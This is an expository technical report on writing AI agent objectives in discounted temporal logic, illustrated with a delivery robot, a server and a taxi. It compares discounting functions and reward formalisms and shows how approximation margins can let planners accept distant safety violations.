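# Temporal logic specifications for AI agent objectives and the discounting of distant outcomes

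## Temporal logic, agents and discounting: what the reader needs first

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as that a server will eventually answer every request or that two trains will never be on the same stretch of track at once. Computer scientists use it mainly for model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formula. The same formulas can serve as objectives. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a recent shift from checking finished systems to computing controllers that satisfy a given formula, with examples that include mobile robots in offices and care homes.

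An ordinary temporal logic formula is either satisfied or not, no matter how long it takes. Discounting changes this by giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. A delivery robot that must reach a desk and must never spill its load can illustrate all the basic ideas.

### The robot as a graph

The robot starts at a depot. A ramp leads straight to the desk, but the load may tip over on it. The other route, through a corridor and a lift, is safe but takes one more step.

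| State | Labels | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| depot | none | depot, ramp, corridor |
| ramp | ramp | desk, spilled |
| corridor | none | lift |
| lift | none | desk |
| desk | goal | desk |
| spilled | spill | spilled |

This table describes a Kripke structure, the standard model in the field. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) define it as a finite set of states, a relation that gives every state at least one successor, and a function that assigns to each state the basic statements true there. A formula can refer only to these basic statements, called atomic propositions. Modelers use them to leave out detail. In *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (2026), for instance, a position on a grid becomes the single proposition "atCoffeePlace".

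A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows. Every state has a successor, so a path can always continue, and a robot that has finished its work stays at the desk for ever. The paths from the depot include "depot, ramp, desk, desk, ...", "depot, corridor, lift, desk, desk, ...", "depot, ramp, spilled, spilled, ..." and the idle path, on which the robot never leaves the depot.

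The graph has one serious gap, which is that it doesn't distinguish the robot's choices from outcomes it can't control. The robot chooses where to go from the depot, but physics determines whether the load tips on the ramp, and a Kripke structure records both as arrows. A verifier that checks every path still works, because the bad path is among those checked. But a planner that picks the best path fails in this example, because it would pick the path on which the load doesn't tip, as if the robot could choose that outcome.

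A Markov decision process (MDP) separates actions from their results. Each action available in a state leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. Suppose that driving on from the ramp leads to the desk with probability 0.9 and to a spill with probability 0.1, while every other action has only one possible result. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) labels the states of an MDP as above, so the same formulas apply to it. The model assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as a simplification of the general case, where an agent sees only partial signs of the true state.

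In an MDP the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far, but it can't choose the path that results. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. Once such a policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains. Every set of paths that a formula can describe then has a definite probability. For example, the agent delivers with probability 0.9 under the policy "take the ramp" and with probability 1 under "take the corridor".

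### Formulas for goals and prohibitions

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about one path at a time. It adds four temporal operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (∧, ∨, ¬):

- X ("next"): X ramp means that the robot is on the ramp one step from now.
- F ("eventually"): F goal means that the robot reaches the desk at some point.
- G ("always"): G ¬spill means that the load never spills.
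- U ("until"): ¬spill U goal means that the robot reaches the desk, and that the load stays upright up to then.

Only X and U are basic operators. F goal abbreviates "true U goal", and G ¬spill abbreviates ¬F spill. The robot's task is F goal ∧ G ¬spill. On this map the until-formula above is equivalent, because nothing happens after delivery. If the robot drove off again with another load, the until-formula would permit a spill on the second trip, which the conjunction forbids. It is easy to write one formula when the task calls for the other. The operators can also be nested. GF goal, "always eventually goal", requires the robot to be at the desk infinitely often, which suits a robot that makes deliveries indefinitely.

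G ¬spill is a safety requirement, which means that something bad must never happen. If the robot spills, the path up to that step is enough to prove the violation. The newsletter Computer Things similarly notes that a system that violates a safety property can do so in a finite number of steps. F goal is a liveness requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite observation can refute it, because a robot that has sat in the depot for a million steps may still set off and deliver.

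Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Reach the desk within ten steps" is a safety requirement because an observer knows by step ten whether the robot has failed. Deadlines are often a good way to keep a robot from delaying, but this one treats arrival at step two the same as arrival at step ten, and arrival at step eleven as complete failure. In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) object to deadlines because they divide the future into finitely many zones, whereas near and far differ by degree.

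De Alfaro (2003) pointed out in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* that the plain operators have the opposite fault, because the result can depend on events too remote for anyone to care about. F goal holds even if the robot arrives long after the building has closed for good. G ¬spill fails even if the only spill comes long after any robot would have worn out. For the robot at the depot, the corridor is the better choice under F goal ∧ G ¬spill (probability 1 against 0.9), and the extra step doesn't affect that probability.

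### Büchi automata and lassos

Algorithms usually first translate a formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the labels along a path. It accepts the path if some run of the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For F goal ∧ G ¬spill, three states are enough. The machine starts in "waiting" and moves from there to "delivered" when it reads goal. If it reads spill in either state, it moves to "failed" and never leaves. Only "delivered" is accepting. If the robot idles forever, the machine stays in "waiting" and rejects the path.

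The next step pairs each state of the robot with each state of the automaton, which gives a larger but finite graph called the product. An algorithm then searches the product for a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often. The search can end because the product is finite. Any such path must visit some accepting pair twice, and the stretch between the two visits can repeat for ever. So if an accepting path exists, one exists in the form of a lasso, a finite start followed by a loop. An example is "depot, corridor, lift, then desk for ever", which a computer can store in four entries.

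Verification and planning use the same search with different inputs. A verifier translates the negation of the requirement, and any lasso the search finds is a counterexample, such as "depot for ever". A planner for a deterministic system translates the requirement itself, and the lasso is the plan. Lassos are also convenient for discounting because, as Almagor and colleagues observe, each has only finitely many distinct continuations. An algorithm can therefore compute the value of a discounted formula on a lasso by taking a maximum or minimum over finitely many numbers.

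Learning algorithms also use a product, in this case of the automaton and an MDP. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the reward on this product so that, under stated assumptions, the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward also maximizes the probability of meeting the automaton's acceptance condition. The automaton's state also serves as memory, because it records how much of the task the agent has completed.

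### Geometric discounting and the reasons for it

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually states an objective as numbers instead of formulas. The agent receives a reward r_t at each step t, and its policy should maximise the expected value of

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + ...

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, hence the name geometric discounting.

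One reason to discount is to make the agent prefer earlier rewards to later ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its destination. Discounting gives this agent an incentive to hurry, because each wasted step reduces the value of a reward that would otherwise be worth the same whenever it came.

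This preference can change the delivery robot's route. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the desk and no separate penalty for a spill. The corridor gets it there at step 3, for a value of γ³. The ramp gets it there at step 2 with probability 0.9, for a value of 0.9γ². At γ = 0.95 the corridor has the higher value, 0.857 compared with 0.812. At γ = 0.8 the ramp does, 0.576 compared with 0.512. The two routes tie at γ = 0.9. The choice of γ therefore determines how much risk of a spill the robot will accept to arrive one step sooner.

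The second reason is mathematical. Without discounting, a robot that earns 1 at every step for ever and one that earns 2 both have infinite totals, so their totals can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20. Discounting also helps the standard algorithms, which estimate the value of each state from the values of its successors and repeat the calculation until the estimates settle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the repeated step is a contraction when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge.

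The third reason is that the agent may stop. If the robot has a chance of 1−γ of breaking down after each step, the probability that it is still running at step t is γ^t, and its expected undiscounted reward up to the breakdown equals the discounted sum. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns agents that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, introduces γ to ensure convergence and then interprets it this way. The interpretation is true only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step and γ equals one minus that chance. A factor of 0.9 implies an expected life of ten steps and a factor of 0.99 implies a hundred, but few robots come with a stated expected life.

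Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, lists similar readings of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a trick to bound an infinite sum. It also gives an example in which the best choice depends on γ. An agent makes one choice among three and then follows a fixed course. At γ = 0.9 the choices are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best. If only the long-run average counts, the third is best.

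The reasons for discounting can conflict in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* holds that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but reports that in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, a lower factor generally gives more stable performance even when the objective includes no discounting. An engineer may therefore lower the factor to stabilize training and unintentionally change what the agent optimizes for.

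### How discounting entered verification

Economists had long used discounting, and Shapley used it in game theory in 1953, well before anyone applied it to program correctness. Nakagawa and Hasuo credit Luca de Alfaro and his co-authors with introducing it to formal methods. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued that for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the remote future is less troubling than a possible bug today. They also claimed that small changes to a system cause only small changes in the values of its discounted properties, and that an algorithm can compute those values to any desired precision.

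The first of these benefits addresses a weakness of the yes-or-no setting. A robot that makes deliveries forever satisfies G ¬spill with certainty if its chance of a spill on each trip is exactly zero. If the chance is one in a million, the robot will eventually spill with probability 1, so the probability that G ¬spill holds drops to zero. No one can measure a robot well enough to tell these cases apart. In de Alfaro's companion paper of the same year, a path that reaches its target after k steps receives a score of α^k, for a discount factor α, and a path that stays safe for k steps receives 1−α^k. If α is close enough to 1 for the score to reflect many trips, but far fewer than a million, the two robots receive almost equal scores.

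Both 2003 papers use fixpoint algorithms, which repeat a one-step calculation until the result stops changing. De Alfaro wrote his specifications in the µ-calculus, a logic of such calculations that is powerful but hard to read. Within months, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003) discounted the operators of a more familiar notation, CTL, in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties*. CTL is a branching-time logic whose formulas describe what holds in all or some of the futures possible from a state. The journal version has the same title (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005).

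Their work revealed an ambiguity that the yes-or-no setting had hidden. Suppose that a quantity is 0.2 now and will move to 1 or 0 with equal probability at the next step, and that the discount factor α is 0.8. The formula "eventually a high value" can then be evaluated in two ways. An observer who records the best discounted level on each path gets 0.8 or 0.2, an average of 0.5. A controller who must decide now whether to stop or continue can get 0.2 by stopping or an expected 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by continuing, so the formula is worth 0.4. Both readings are reasonable. The paper recommends the observer's reading for specifying systems and the controller's for controlling them, and gives algorithms for both that run in time polynomial in the size of the system.

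A practical treatment of discounting in LTL itself came later. One could translate LTL into the µ-calculus and use the earlier algorithms, but the translation can make formulas exponentially longer, and the result is only an approximation. An earlier discounted version of LTL had replaced every temporal operator with a discounted one, so it could not express a plain "eventually". In 2014, Almagor and colleagues instead added a discounted "until" beside the ordinary one, and allowed any discounting function that strictly decreases to 0. Their algorithm decides exactly whether every path of a model reaches a given value. For exponential discounting, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. Nakagawa and Hasuo, also in 2014, studied how to find a single path whose value is within a chosen margin of the best. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends discounting to several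 agents, each with its own strategy.

The logic of Almagor and colleagues has both discounted and undiscounted operators, so a designer can discount the robot's delivery, so that sooner is better, and leave G ¬spill undiscounted, so that a spill at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 1. The syntax also allows the designer to discount both, without any warning that later spills would then count less.

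## Writing an objective in discounted temporal logic

A designer deciding which parts of an objective to discount needs to know how a discount propagates through the rest of the formula. The logic of Almagor and colleagues adds only one operator to LTL, the discounted until φ U_η ψ, and its full definition fits in a short table.

### Syntax and values

A formula is True, an atomic proposition p, or a combination of smaller formulas built with ¬, ∨, X, U and U_η. The subscript η stands for a discounting function, which assigns each step number 0, 1, 2, ... a weight between 0 and 1. The weights strictly decrease and tend to 0. Different operators in one formula may have different discounting functions. In the table, ⟦π, φ⟧ is the satisfaction value of formula φ on path π, and πⁱ is the part of π from step i onwards.

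| Formula | Satisfaction value on π |
|---|---|
| True | 1 |
| p | 1 if p holds in the first state of π, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − ⟦π, φ⟧ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ⟦π, φ⟧ and ⟦π, ψ⟧ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ⟦π, φ⟧ and ⟦π, ψ⟧ |
| X φ | ⟦π¹, φ⟧ |
| φ U ψ | supremum over i of the smallest among ⟦πⁱ, ψ⟧ and all ⟦πʲ, φ⟧ with j < i |
| φ U_η ψ | supremum over i of the smallest among η(i)·⟦πⁱ, ψ⟧ and all η(j)·⟦πʲ, φ⟧ with j < i |

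The supremum is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when one exists. Without U_η, every value is 0 or 1, and the table gives the ordinary meaning of LTL.

F_η φ abbreviates True U_η φ, and G_η φ abbreviates ¬F_η ¬φ. Substituting these into the table gives:

- F_η φ has the value sup over i of η(i)·⟦πⁱ, φ⟧.
- G_η φ has the value inf over i of 1 − η(i)·(1 − ⟦πⁱ, φ⟧).

For an atomic proposition p, F_η p has value η(i) if p first holds at step i, and 0 if p never holds. G_η p has value 1 − η(i) if p first fails at step i, and 1 if p never fails.

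Some formulas that are always true in ordinary logic can have values below 1 when values can lie between 0 and 1. If φ has value 0.5, then φ ∨ ¬φ also has value 0.5. So does φ → φ, because φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. Implications are therefore easiest to read when the left side is an atomic proposition such as "request", which is either true or false.

The discounted until also discounts its left side. This makes no difference if both sides are simply true or false at each step, because earlier steps always have more weight than the step where the right side holds. It does matter for graded quantities such as a battery level, which Almagor and colleagues allow as atomic propositions with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the battery stays at 0.6, the robot reaches the desk at step 3, and η(i) = 0.9^i. In "battery U_η goal", the right side contributes 0.9³ = 0.729, and the left side contributes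 0.6, 0.54 and 0.486 at steps 0, 1 and 2. The formula's value is the smallest of these, 0.486. If the definition discounted only the right side, the value would be 0.6.

### Formulas on short paths

With η(i) = 0.9^i again, the robot's task F_η goal ∧ G ¬spill has value min(0.729, 1) = 0.729 on the path through the corridor. On the path over the ramp, its value is 0.81 if the load stays upright and 0 if it spills. Its value on the idle path is also 0. Almagor and colleagues define the value of a Kripke structure as the infimum over its paths, so the robot's graph has value 0. This is the value needed for verification, but planning requires the value of the best path.

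Consider a server and the nested formula G(request → F_η grant). A request arrives at step 0 and the server grants it at step 2. Another arrives at step 5 and the server grants it at step 9, and no more requests follow. F_η grant is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at step 0 and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 at step 5. The implication is worth 1 at every other step because there is no request. G takes the infimum of these values, so the formula is worth 0.656, the value of the slower response. The formula is worth 1 if no request ever arrives, so a designer whose agent can turn requests away needs to separately rule out raising the value that way.

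### Which operators to discount

The server formula has two temporal operators, and the designer can discount either, both or neither. The next table gives the formula's value in each of these four cases, for the path above and for a second path on which the server never grants the request from step 5.

| Formula | Both granted | Second never granted |
|---|---|---|
| G(request → F grant) | 1 | 0 |
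| G(request → F_η grant) | 0.656 | 0 |
| G_η(request → F grant) | 1 | 0.410 |
| G_η(request → F_η grant) | 0.797 | 0.410 |

Discounting the inner F gives slow responses a lower value than quick ones. Discounting the outer G makes failures count less the later they begin, so a path with a permanent failure can still have a substantial value. This is dangerous if the failure is a safety violation. The second row is the natural choice for most service requirements, because later customers deserve the same service as earlier ones.

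The discounted formula in the second row is stricter than the plain LTL one, because it has a positive value only if the server keeps all its waits below some common bound. Suppose each request takes one step longer to answer than the one before. The server answers every request, so the plain LTL formula holds, but the values 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on tend to 0, so the discounted formula has value 0. Almagor and colleagues note that no LTL formula holds on exactly the paths where GF_η p has a positive value.

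The position of the discount also determines which delay counts. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write a taxi's task as F(pickup ∧ F dropoff). Suppose the taxi picks up its passenger at step 4 and drops them off at step 10. F_η(pickup ∧ F dropoff) counts only the wait for the taxi and has the value 0.9⁴ = 0.656. F(pickup ∧ F_η dropoff) counts only the ride and has the value 0.9⁶ = 0.531. Discounting both operators counts both delays and gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

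Almagor and colleagues give a harder example, a disk on which bits flip at random. A repair procedure works on the whole disk at once. At first it introduces more errors, but the longer it runs, the more it fixes. They express the quality of the disk as

GF_η(init ∧ ¬F_μ terminate)

where init and terminate mark the start and end of a repair and μ is a second discounting function. If a repair lasts d steps, F_μ terminate is worth μ(d) at its start, so ¬F_μ terminate is worth 1 − μ(d), which grows with the length of the repair. F_η multiplies this by a weight for the wait until the repair starts. G takes the worst moment, which comes just after a start. Suppose that η(i) = 0.98^i and μ(i) = 0.8^i, and that a repair starts every 20 steps and lasts 10. The worst wait is 19 steps, and the formula is worth 0.681 × 0.893 = 0.608. If every repair lasts only 2 steps, it is worth 0.681 × 0.36 = 0.245.

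The paper argues that the worst-case reading fits this disk because even one very short repair causes many errors. The formula doesn't quite capture that. If a single repair lasts only 2 steps, F_η can draw its value from the next full repair instead, up to 39 steps away, and the formula is worth 0.455 × 0.893 = 0.406. Skipping that repair altogether also gives 0.406, although a short repair damages the disk and a skipped one doesn't. Splitting the formula solves the problem:

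GF_η init ∧ G(init → ¬F_μ terminate)

This version has a value of 0.681 on the full schedule, 0.455 with one repair skipped and 0.36 with one cut short. Any nested formula is worth testing on a few bad paths like these, because such errors are hard to see in the symbols.

### Choosing the discounting function

Almagor and colleagues offer λ^i and 1/(i+1) as natural examples of discounting functions. They have quite different shapes:

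| Steps waited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^i | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 1/(i+1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The function 1/(i+1) halves after one step and then flattens out, and from step 34 onwards it is larger than 0.9^i. It suits a task where an immediate response matters a great deal and the difference between late and very late matters little. Exponential discounting removes the same proportion at every step. A designer who wants an outcome to count half as much after h steps can set λ to 2^(−1/h), which is about 0.933 for a half-life of ten steps.

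The value of a discounted formula depends on how the modeler divides time into steps. If the modeler splits each step into ten smaller ones, a discount factor of 0.9 has to change to its tenth root, about 0.99, to keep the same preferences. Plain LTL operators other than X don't have this problem. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* uses this difference to show what discounting adds. Repeating the first state of a path can change the value of a discounted "eventually" but not the value of a plain one.

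A more serious difference appears when agents revise their plans. Suppose the robot can deliver a partial load, worth 0.6, at step t, or a full load, worth 1, two steps later. Under 1/(i+1) and t = 10, the partial load has value 0.6/11 = 0.055 and the full load 1/13 = 0.077, so the robot plans to wait for the full load. Ten steps later, it evaluates the same formula from its current state, gets 0.6 and 0.333, and takes the partial load. Under exponential discounting, the comparison is between 0.6 and λ² for every t, so the robot has no reason to change its plan. An agent that replans at every step is therefore much easier to predict under λ^i.

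λ^i is also the better choice for nested operators. In the taxi formula with both operators discounted, the weights multiply to λ¹⁰ regardless of when the pickup happens. With 1/(i+1), a pickup at step 1 gives 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05 and a pickup at step 5 gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.028. A pickup halfway through therefore scores lowest, which a designer is unlikely to have intended.

Finally, the discount function affects how much computation the algorithms need, because they must look ahead until the weights become negligible. The function 0.9^i falls below 0.001 after 66 steps, whereas 1/(i+1) takes about a thousand. Almagor and colleagues find that faster discounting produces smaller automata.

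### Combining several goals

Conjunction takes the minimum, so only the worst-served goal affects the result. The average operator ⊕, with value (⟦π, φ⟧ + ⟦π, ψ⟧)/2, lets one goal compensate for another. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel and recharge, with η(i) = 0.9^i for both:

| Plan | Deliver at | Recharge at | F_η deliver ∧ F_η recharge | F_η deliver ⊕ F_η recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
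| A | step 2 | step 9 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| B | step 8 | step 9 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| C | step 5 | step 6 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| D | step 1 | never | 0 | 0.45 |

The minimum gives A and B the same value, although A delivers six steps earlier and both recharge at the same step. The average ranks A above B, but it also ranks D above B, so a robot that never recharges scores better than one that does both jobs late. Adding an undiscounted conjunct, as in (F_η deliver ⊕ F_η recharge) ∧ F recharge, lowers D's value to 0 and leaves the other three unchanged.

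Nakagawa and Hasuo consider ⊕ useful for trade-offs of this sort. Their example is F_η φ ⊕ G_η′ ¬ψ, for an agent that should bring about φ as soon as possible and put off ψ as long as possible, with equal weight on each. Their method also accepts unequal weights and, more generally, any monotone and continuous operator. However, if a logic combines ⊕ with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether every path of a model reaches a given value, a problem called threshold model checking.

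The operator ∇_λ multiplies a formula's value by λ. Almagor and colleagues use it in G(request → (response ∨ ∇_{2/3} X response)), where an immediate response is worth 1 and a response one step later is worth at most 2/3. They show that ∇_λ adds neither expressive power nor complexity. Another operator, ▼_λ, turns a value v into λv + (1−λ), so a failed requirement still contributes at least 1−λ. For instance, F_η goal ∧ ▼_{0.3} G quiet can still be worth up to 0.7 if the robot makes a noise. But because the conjunction takes the minimum, noise doesn't lower the value for a robot that arrives at step 4 or later, since that value is already at most 0.656.

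Discounting can also make the value of a delayed outcome tend towards a number other than 0. Almagor and colleagues define an operator O_{η,z} for which this limit is z. Their example is a scheduler that may run a defragmentation tool when no other process needs the machine. With z = 1/2, running the tool at step i is worth 1/2 + η(i)/2 and never running it is worth 1/2, so running the tool is a bonus rather than a requirement. They suggest a z of 3/4 for a system whose components improve with use.

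The same paper adds operators for the past, including a discounted "since". A designer can then use G(alarm → (True S_η fault)) to require that every alarm follow a recent fault. With a discount factor of 0.9, the implication has value 0.729 at an alarm three steps after the latest fault. Model checking stays in PSPACE for exponential discounting.

### Other ways to discount a temporal logic

The discounted CTL of de Alfaro and colleagues suits systems whose numerical values are uncertain. Each temporal operator directly follows a quantifier over paths. In a plain graph, the quantifiers take the infimum or supremum over all paths, and in an MDP they take the lowest or highest expected value any policy can achieve. Under the observer's reading, the paper's uniform proof that the logic tolerates small changes in the model covers only formulas of limited nesting depth. On MDPs, the time needed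 to check a formula can grow exponentially with its depth. Discounted CTL also can't express some properties that discounted LTL can. For example, it can't require that every path eventually reach a point from which a pendulum stays upright (FG upright), because that formula nests two temporal operators without a quantifier between them.

Discounted CTL also has an operator for averages over time. For a quantity q and a discount factor α, its value on a path is (1−α) times the sum of α^i·q over all steps i. This is the discounted reward of reinforcement learning, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Unlike F_η, the operator adds up value across steps. With α = η = 0.9, a path on which p holds only at step 2 has an average of 0.081, and a path on which p holds from step 2 onwards has an average of 0.81, while F_η p is 0.81 on both. A sum is appropriate when each additional step in a good state adds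 value, as with a machine that earns money while it runs.

Eleni Mandrali's *Weighted LTL with Discounting* (2012), which presents the earlier logic without a plain "eventually", builds such sums into LTL. According to Almagor and colleagues, this gives the logic a clean algebraic theory, but the paper does not cover algorithms.

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, in which values are probabilities. Every temporal operator has a fixed probability μ of expiring at each step. An "eventually" fails if it expires before its event happens, and an "always" succeeds if it expires before a violation. If p first holds at step i, the "eventually" therefore succeeds with probability (1−μ)^i, which equals the value of F_η p for λ = 1−μ. The two logics can assign different values when formulas are combined. If two events both happen at step 2 and μ is 0.1, the conjunction of their "eventually"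 formulas has value 0.81 in discounted LTL but 0.81² ≈ 0.656 in geometric LTL, because the operators expire independently. Littman and colleagues translate each formula into a small MDP and combine it with the environment's MDP, which makes the logic convenient for learning.

*Discounting in Strategy Logic* handles several agents with different degrees of patience. It adds quantifiers over strategies, so that a formula can state that an agent has a strategy that works whatever the others do. In one example, Ann and Bob vote on three job candidates in turn and hire the first whom both accept. Bob wants to hire someone soon, with weight (1/2)^i at step i. Ann wants either the same with weight 1/(i+1), which falls more slowly, or to hire the second candidate at any time, which she doesn't discount. If both accept everyone, they hire the first candidate at step 1 and each goal is worth 0.5. If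 Ann turns down the first candidate, they hire the second, which is worth 1 to her and 0.25 to Bob. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. By the paper's table of values, both holding out for the third candidate is also an equilibrium, worth 0.25 to Ann and 0.125 to Bob.

In this logic, a discounting function must only never increase, so its weights can reach 0 and stay there. Designers can therefore write a hard deadline as a discounting function, as the paper does for negotiations that must end within n rounds. Discounted LTL requires a strictly decreasing function, so its weights approach 0 without reaching it.

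### Formulas compared with rewards

Littman and colleagues use an example to show how a reward can misrepresent a simple task. Action a₁ passes through a bad state once and then certainly reaches the goal. Action a₂ reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1−p, and with probability p leaves the agent in a bad state forever. The task is to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, written ¬bad U goal. Action a₁ never achieves this, so a₂ is better for every p below 1.

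Now suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Action a₂ then has the higher expected reward only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. Any r above 0.16 satisfies this condition at p = 0.1, but no penalty does at p = 0.3. This is because an agent stuck in a bad state forever accumulates five times the discounted penalty of an agent that passes through once, so when p is 0.2 or more, the expected penalty of a₂ is at least as high as that of a₁.

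The paper's conclusion that no reward function creates the right incentives here is too strong. A designer who knew the map could penalize only the state on the way to the goal and not the trap. But that reward would be specific to one map, whereas ¬bad U goal suits any map with the same labels. A more general remedy is to remember whether the agent has already entered a bad state and penalize only the first entry. The translation of a geometric formula provides this memory automatically.

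Even with memory, discounted rewards can't express every objective that LTL can. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of memoryless policies each can produce. The 17 include ordinary LTL, discounted rewards on transitions, and reward machines, which add a finite memory to such rewards. LTL can produce rankings that neither kind of reward can, because small changes in a policy cause only small changes in its expected discounted reward.

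A guard robot that must never leave its post illustrates this. Under its policy, the robot leaves with probability δ at each step and never returns. As with the delivery robot's rare spills, the probability of satisfying G post is 1 at δ = 0 and 0 at any higher δ. With a reward of 1 for each step at the post and a discount factor of 0.9, the policy earns 10 at δ = 0 and 9.91 at δ = 0.001. No discounted reward can reproduce the LTL ranking, because it would have to give every policy with δ above 0 the same value, and by continuity the policy with δ = 0 would then have that value too.

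Discounting the formula removes this advantage. With λ = 0.9, G_η post has an expected value of 1 at δ = 0 and 0.991 at δ = 0.001. So a designer who discounts a G loses the sharp distinction between "never" and "hardly ever", which LTL can express and discounted rewards can't.

Rewards can rank outcomes more finely than plain LTL. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one path, and an LTL formula is either true or false on that path. Subramani and colleagues point out that LTL therefore can't rank three such policies strictly, while rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can. Discounted LTL isn't among the 17 formalisms they compare, but it can also rank three such policies strictly. On the robot's map, if the load never tipped, F_η goal would give 0.81 for the ramp, 0.729 for the corridor and 0 for staying at the depot.

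Their results still limit what discounted LTL can express. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a discounted formula is maximizing the expected value of a function from paths to numbers, and the paper includes that general class. No function in the class can express the goal that a given path should occur with probability at least 0.5, with anything above 0.5 equally good. A function that favors the path must score it above the alternatives, so a higher probability always gives a higher expected value. The designer has to apply the 0.5 threshold to the probability itself, outside the formula.

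## When discounting leads an optimal agent to accept late safety violations

If an agent optimizes exactly and its only objective is a discounted safety requirement, it never accepts a violation it could avoid. It can accept late violations once its plan may fall short of the best value by some margin, or once it has another goal to pursue. How late they must be depends on how the objective combines safety with the other goal. If the objective joins them with a plain "and", the agent can accept a violation at step 5.

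The calculations below are original to this report. They use the definitions of Almagor and colleagues, with η(i) = 0.9^i unless stated otherwise. The proposition "safe" is true at each step where no violation occurs.

### Safety as the only objective

G_η safe has value 1 − 0.9^k if the first violation comes at step k, and 1 if there is none. A first violation at step 10 therefore lowers the value by 0.349, and one at step 100 lowers it by 0.00003. Nakagawa and Hasuo correctly describe the effect of a far-off violation as small, but even a small reduction determines the optimal choice when no other objective competes with safety. If the agent can follow a path without violations, that path has value 1 and every path with a violation has a lower value. The same holds in an MDP, where the expected value is 1 only if the probability of a violation is 0.

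Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a matching result for control systems in *Safe Value Functions*. In discrete time, a controller's "discounted risk" is the discount factor raised to the number of steps until failure. This risk is 0 if and only if the system never fails.

The argument depends on the weights staying above 0. Under the hard deadlines in *Discounting in Strategy Logic*, the weights drop to 0, so a violation after the deadline doesn't affect the score. The argument also depends on exact arithmetic. In the double-precision format that most software uses, 1 − 0.9^k rounds to exactly 1 from step 356 onwards, so a violation that late gets the same score as no violation. Storing the loss 0.9^k directly, instead of subtracting it from 1, preserves the difference until around step 7,000.

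### What a margin lets through

Planning algorithms often look for any plan whose value is within a margin ε of the best. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, such an algorithm can accept a plan that violates the safety requirement at step 44 or later, because the violation lowers the plan's value by at most 0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097. This holds even if the agent could avoid the violation without giving up any reward. The algorithm may still return the safe plan, but its guarantee doesn't require it to. It may also never examine events beyond its event horizon, which is the number of steps after which discounted events are too small to matter at the given margin.

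The next table gives the first step at which a violation fits within the margin.

| Margin ε | 0.9^i | 0.99^i | 1/(i+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 230 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 459 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 688 | 999 |

Under exponential discounting, making the margin ten times smaller adds a fixed number of protected steps, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and 229 for λ = 0.99. Under the discount 1/(i+1), it multiplies the number of protected steps by about ten.

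In an MDP, an earlier violation can still fall within a margin of 0.01 if it is unlikely. A 10% chance of a violation at step 22 lowers the expected value by 0.1 × 0.098 = 0.0098. The guard robot that leaves its post with probability 0.001 at each step is also within the margin, because this lowers its expected value by only about 0.009.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, count this tolerance as an advantage. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another carries a small risk of unknown size at each step. No number of trials chosen in advance will reliably tell the two apart, so under the undiscounted requirement an agent has no guarantee of learning a near-optimal policy. That is a good reason to tolerate the risky action during learning, but the margin also permits the action when a planner already knows the probabilities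 and this reason doesn't apply.

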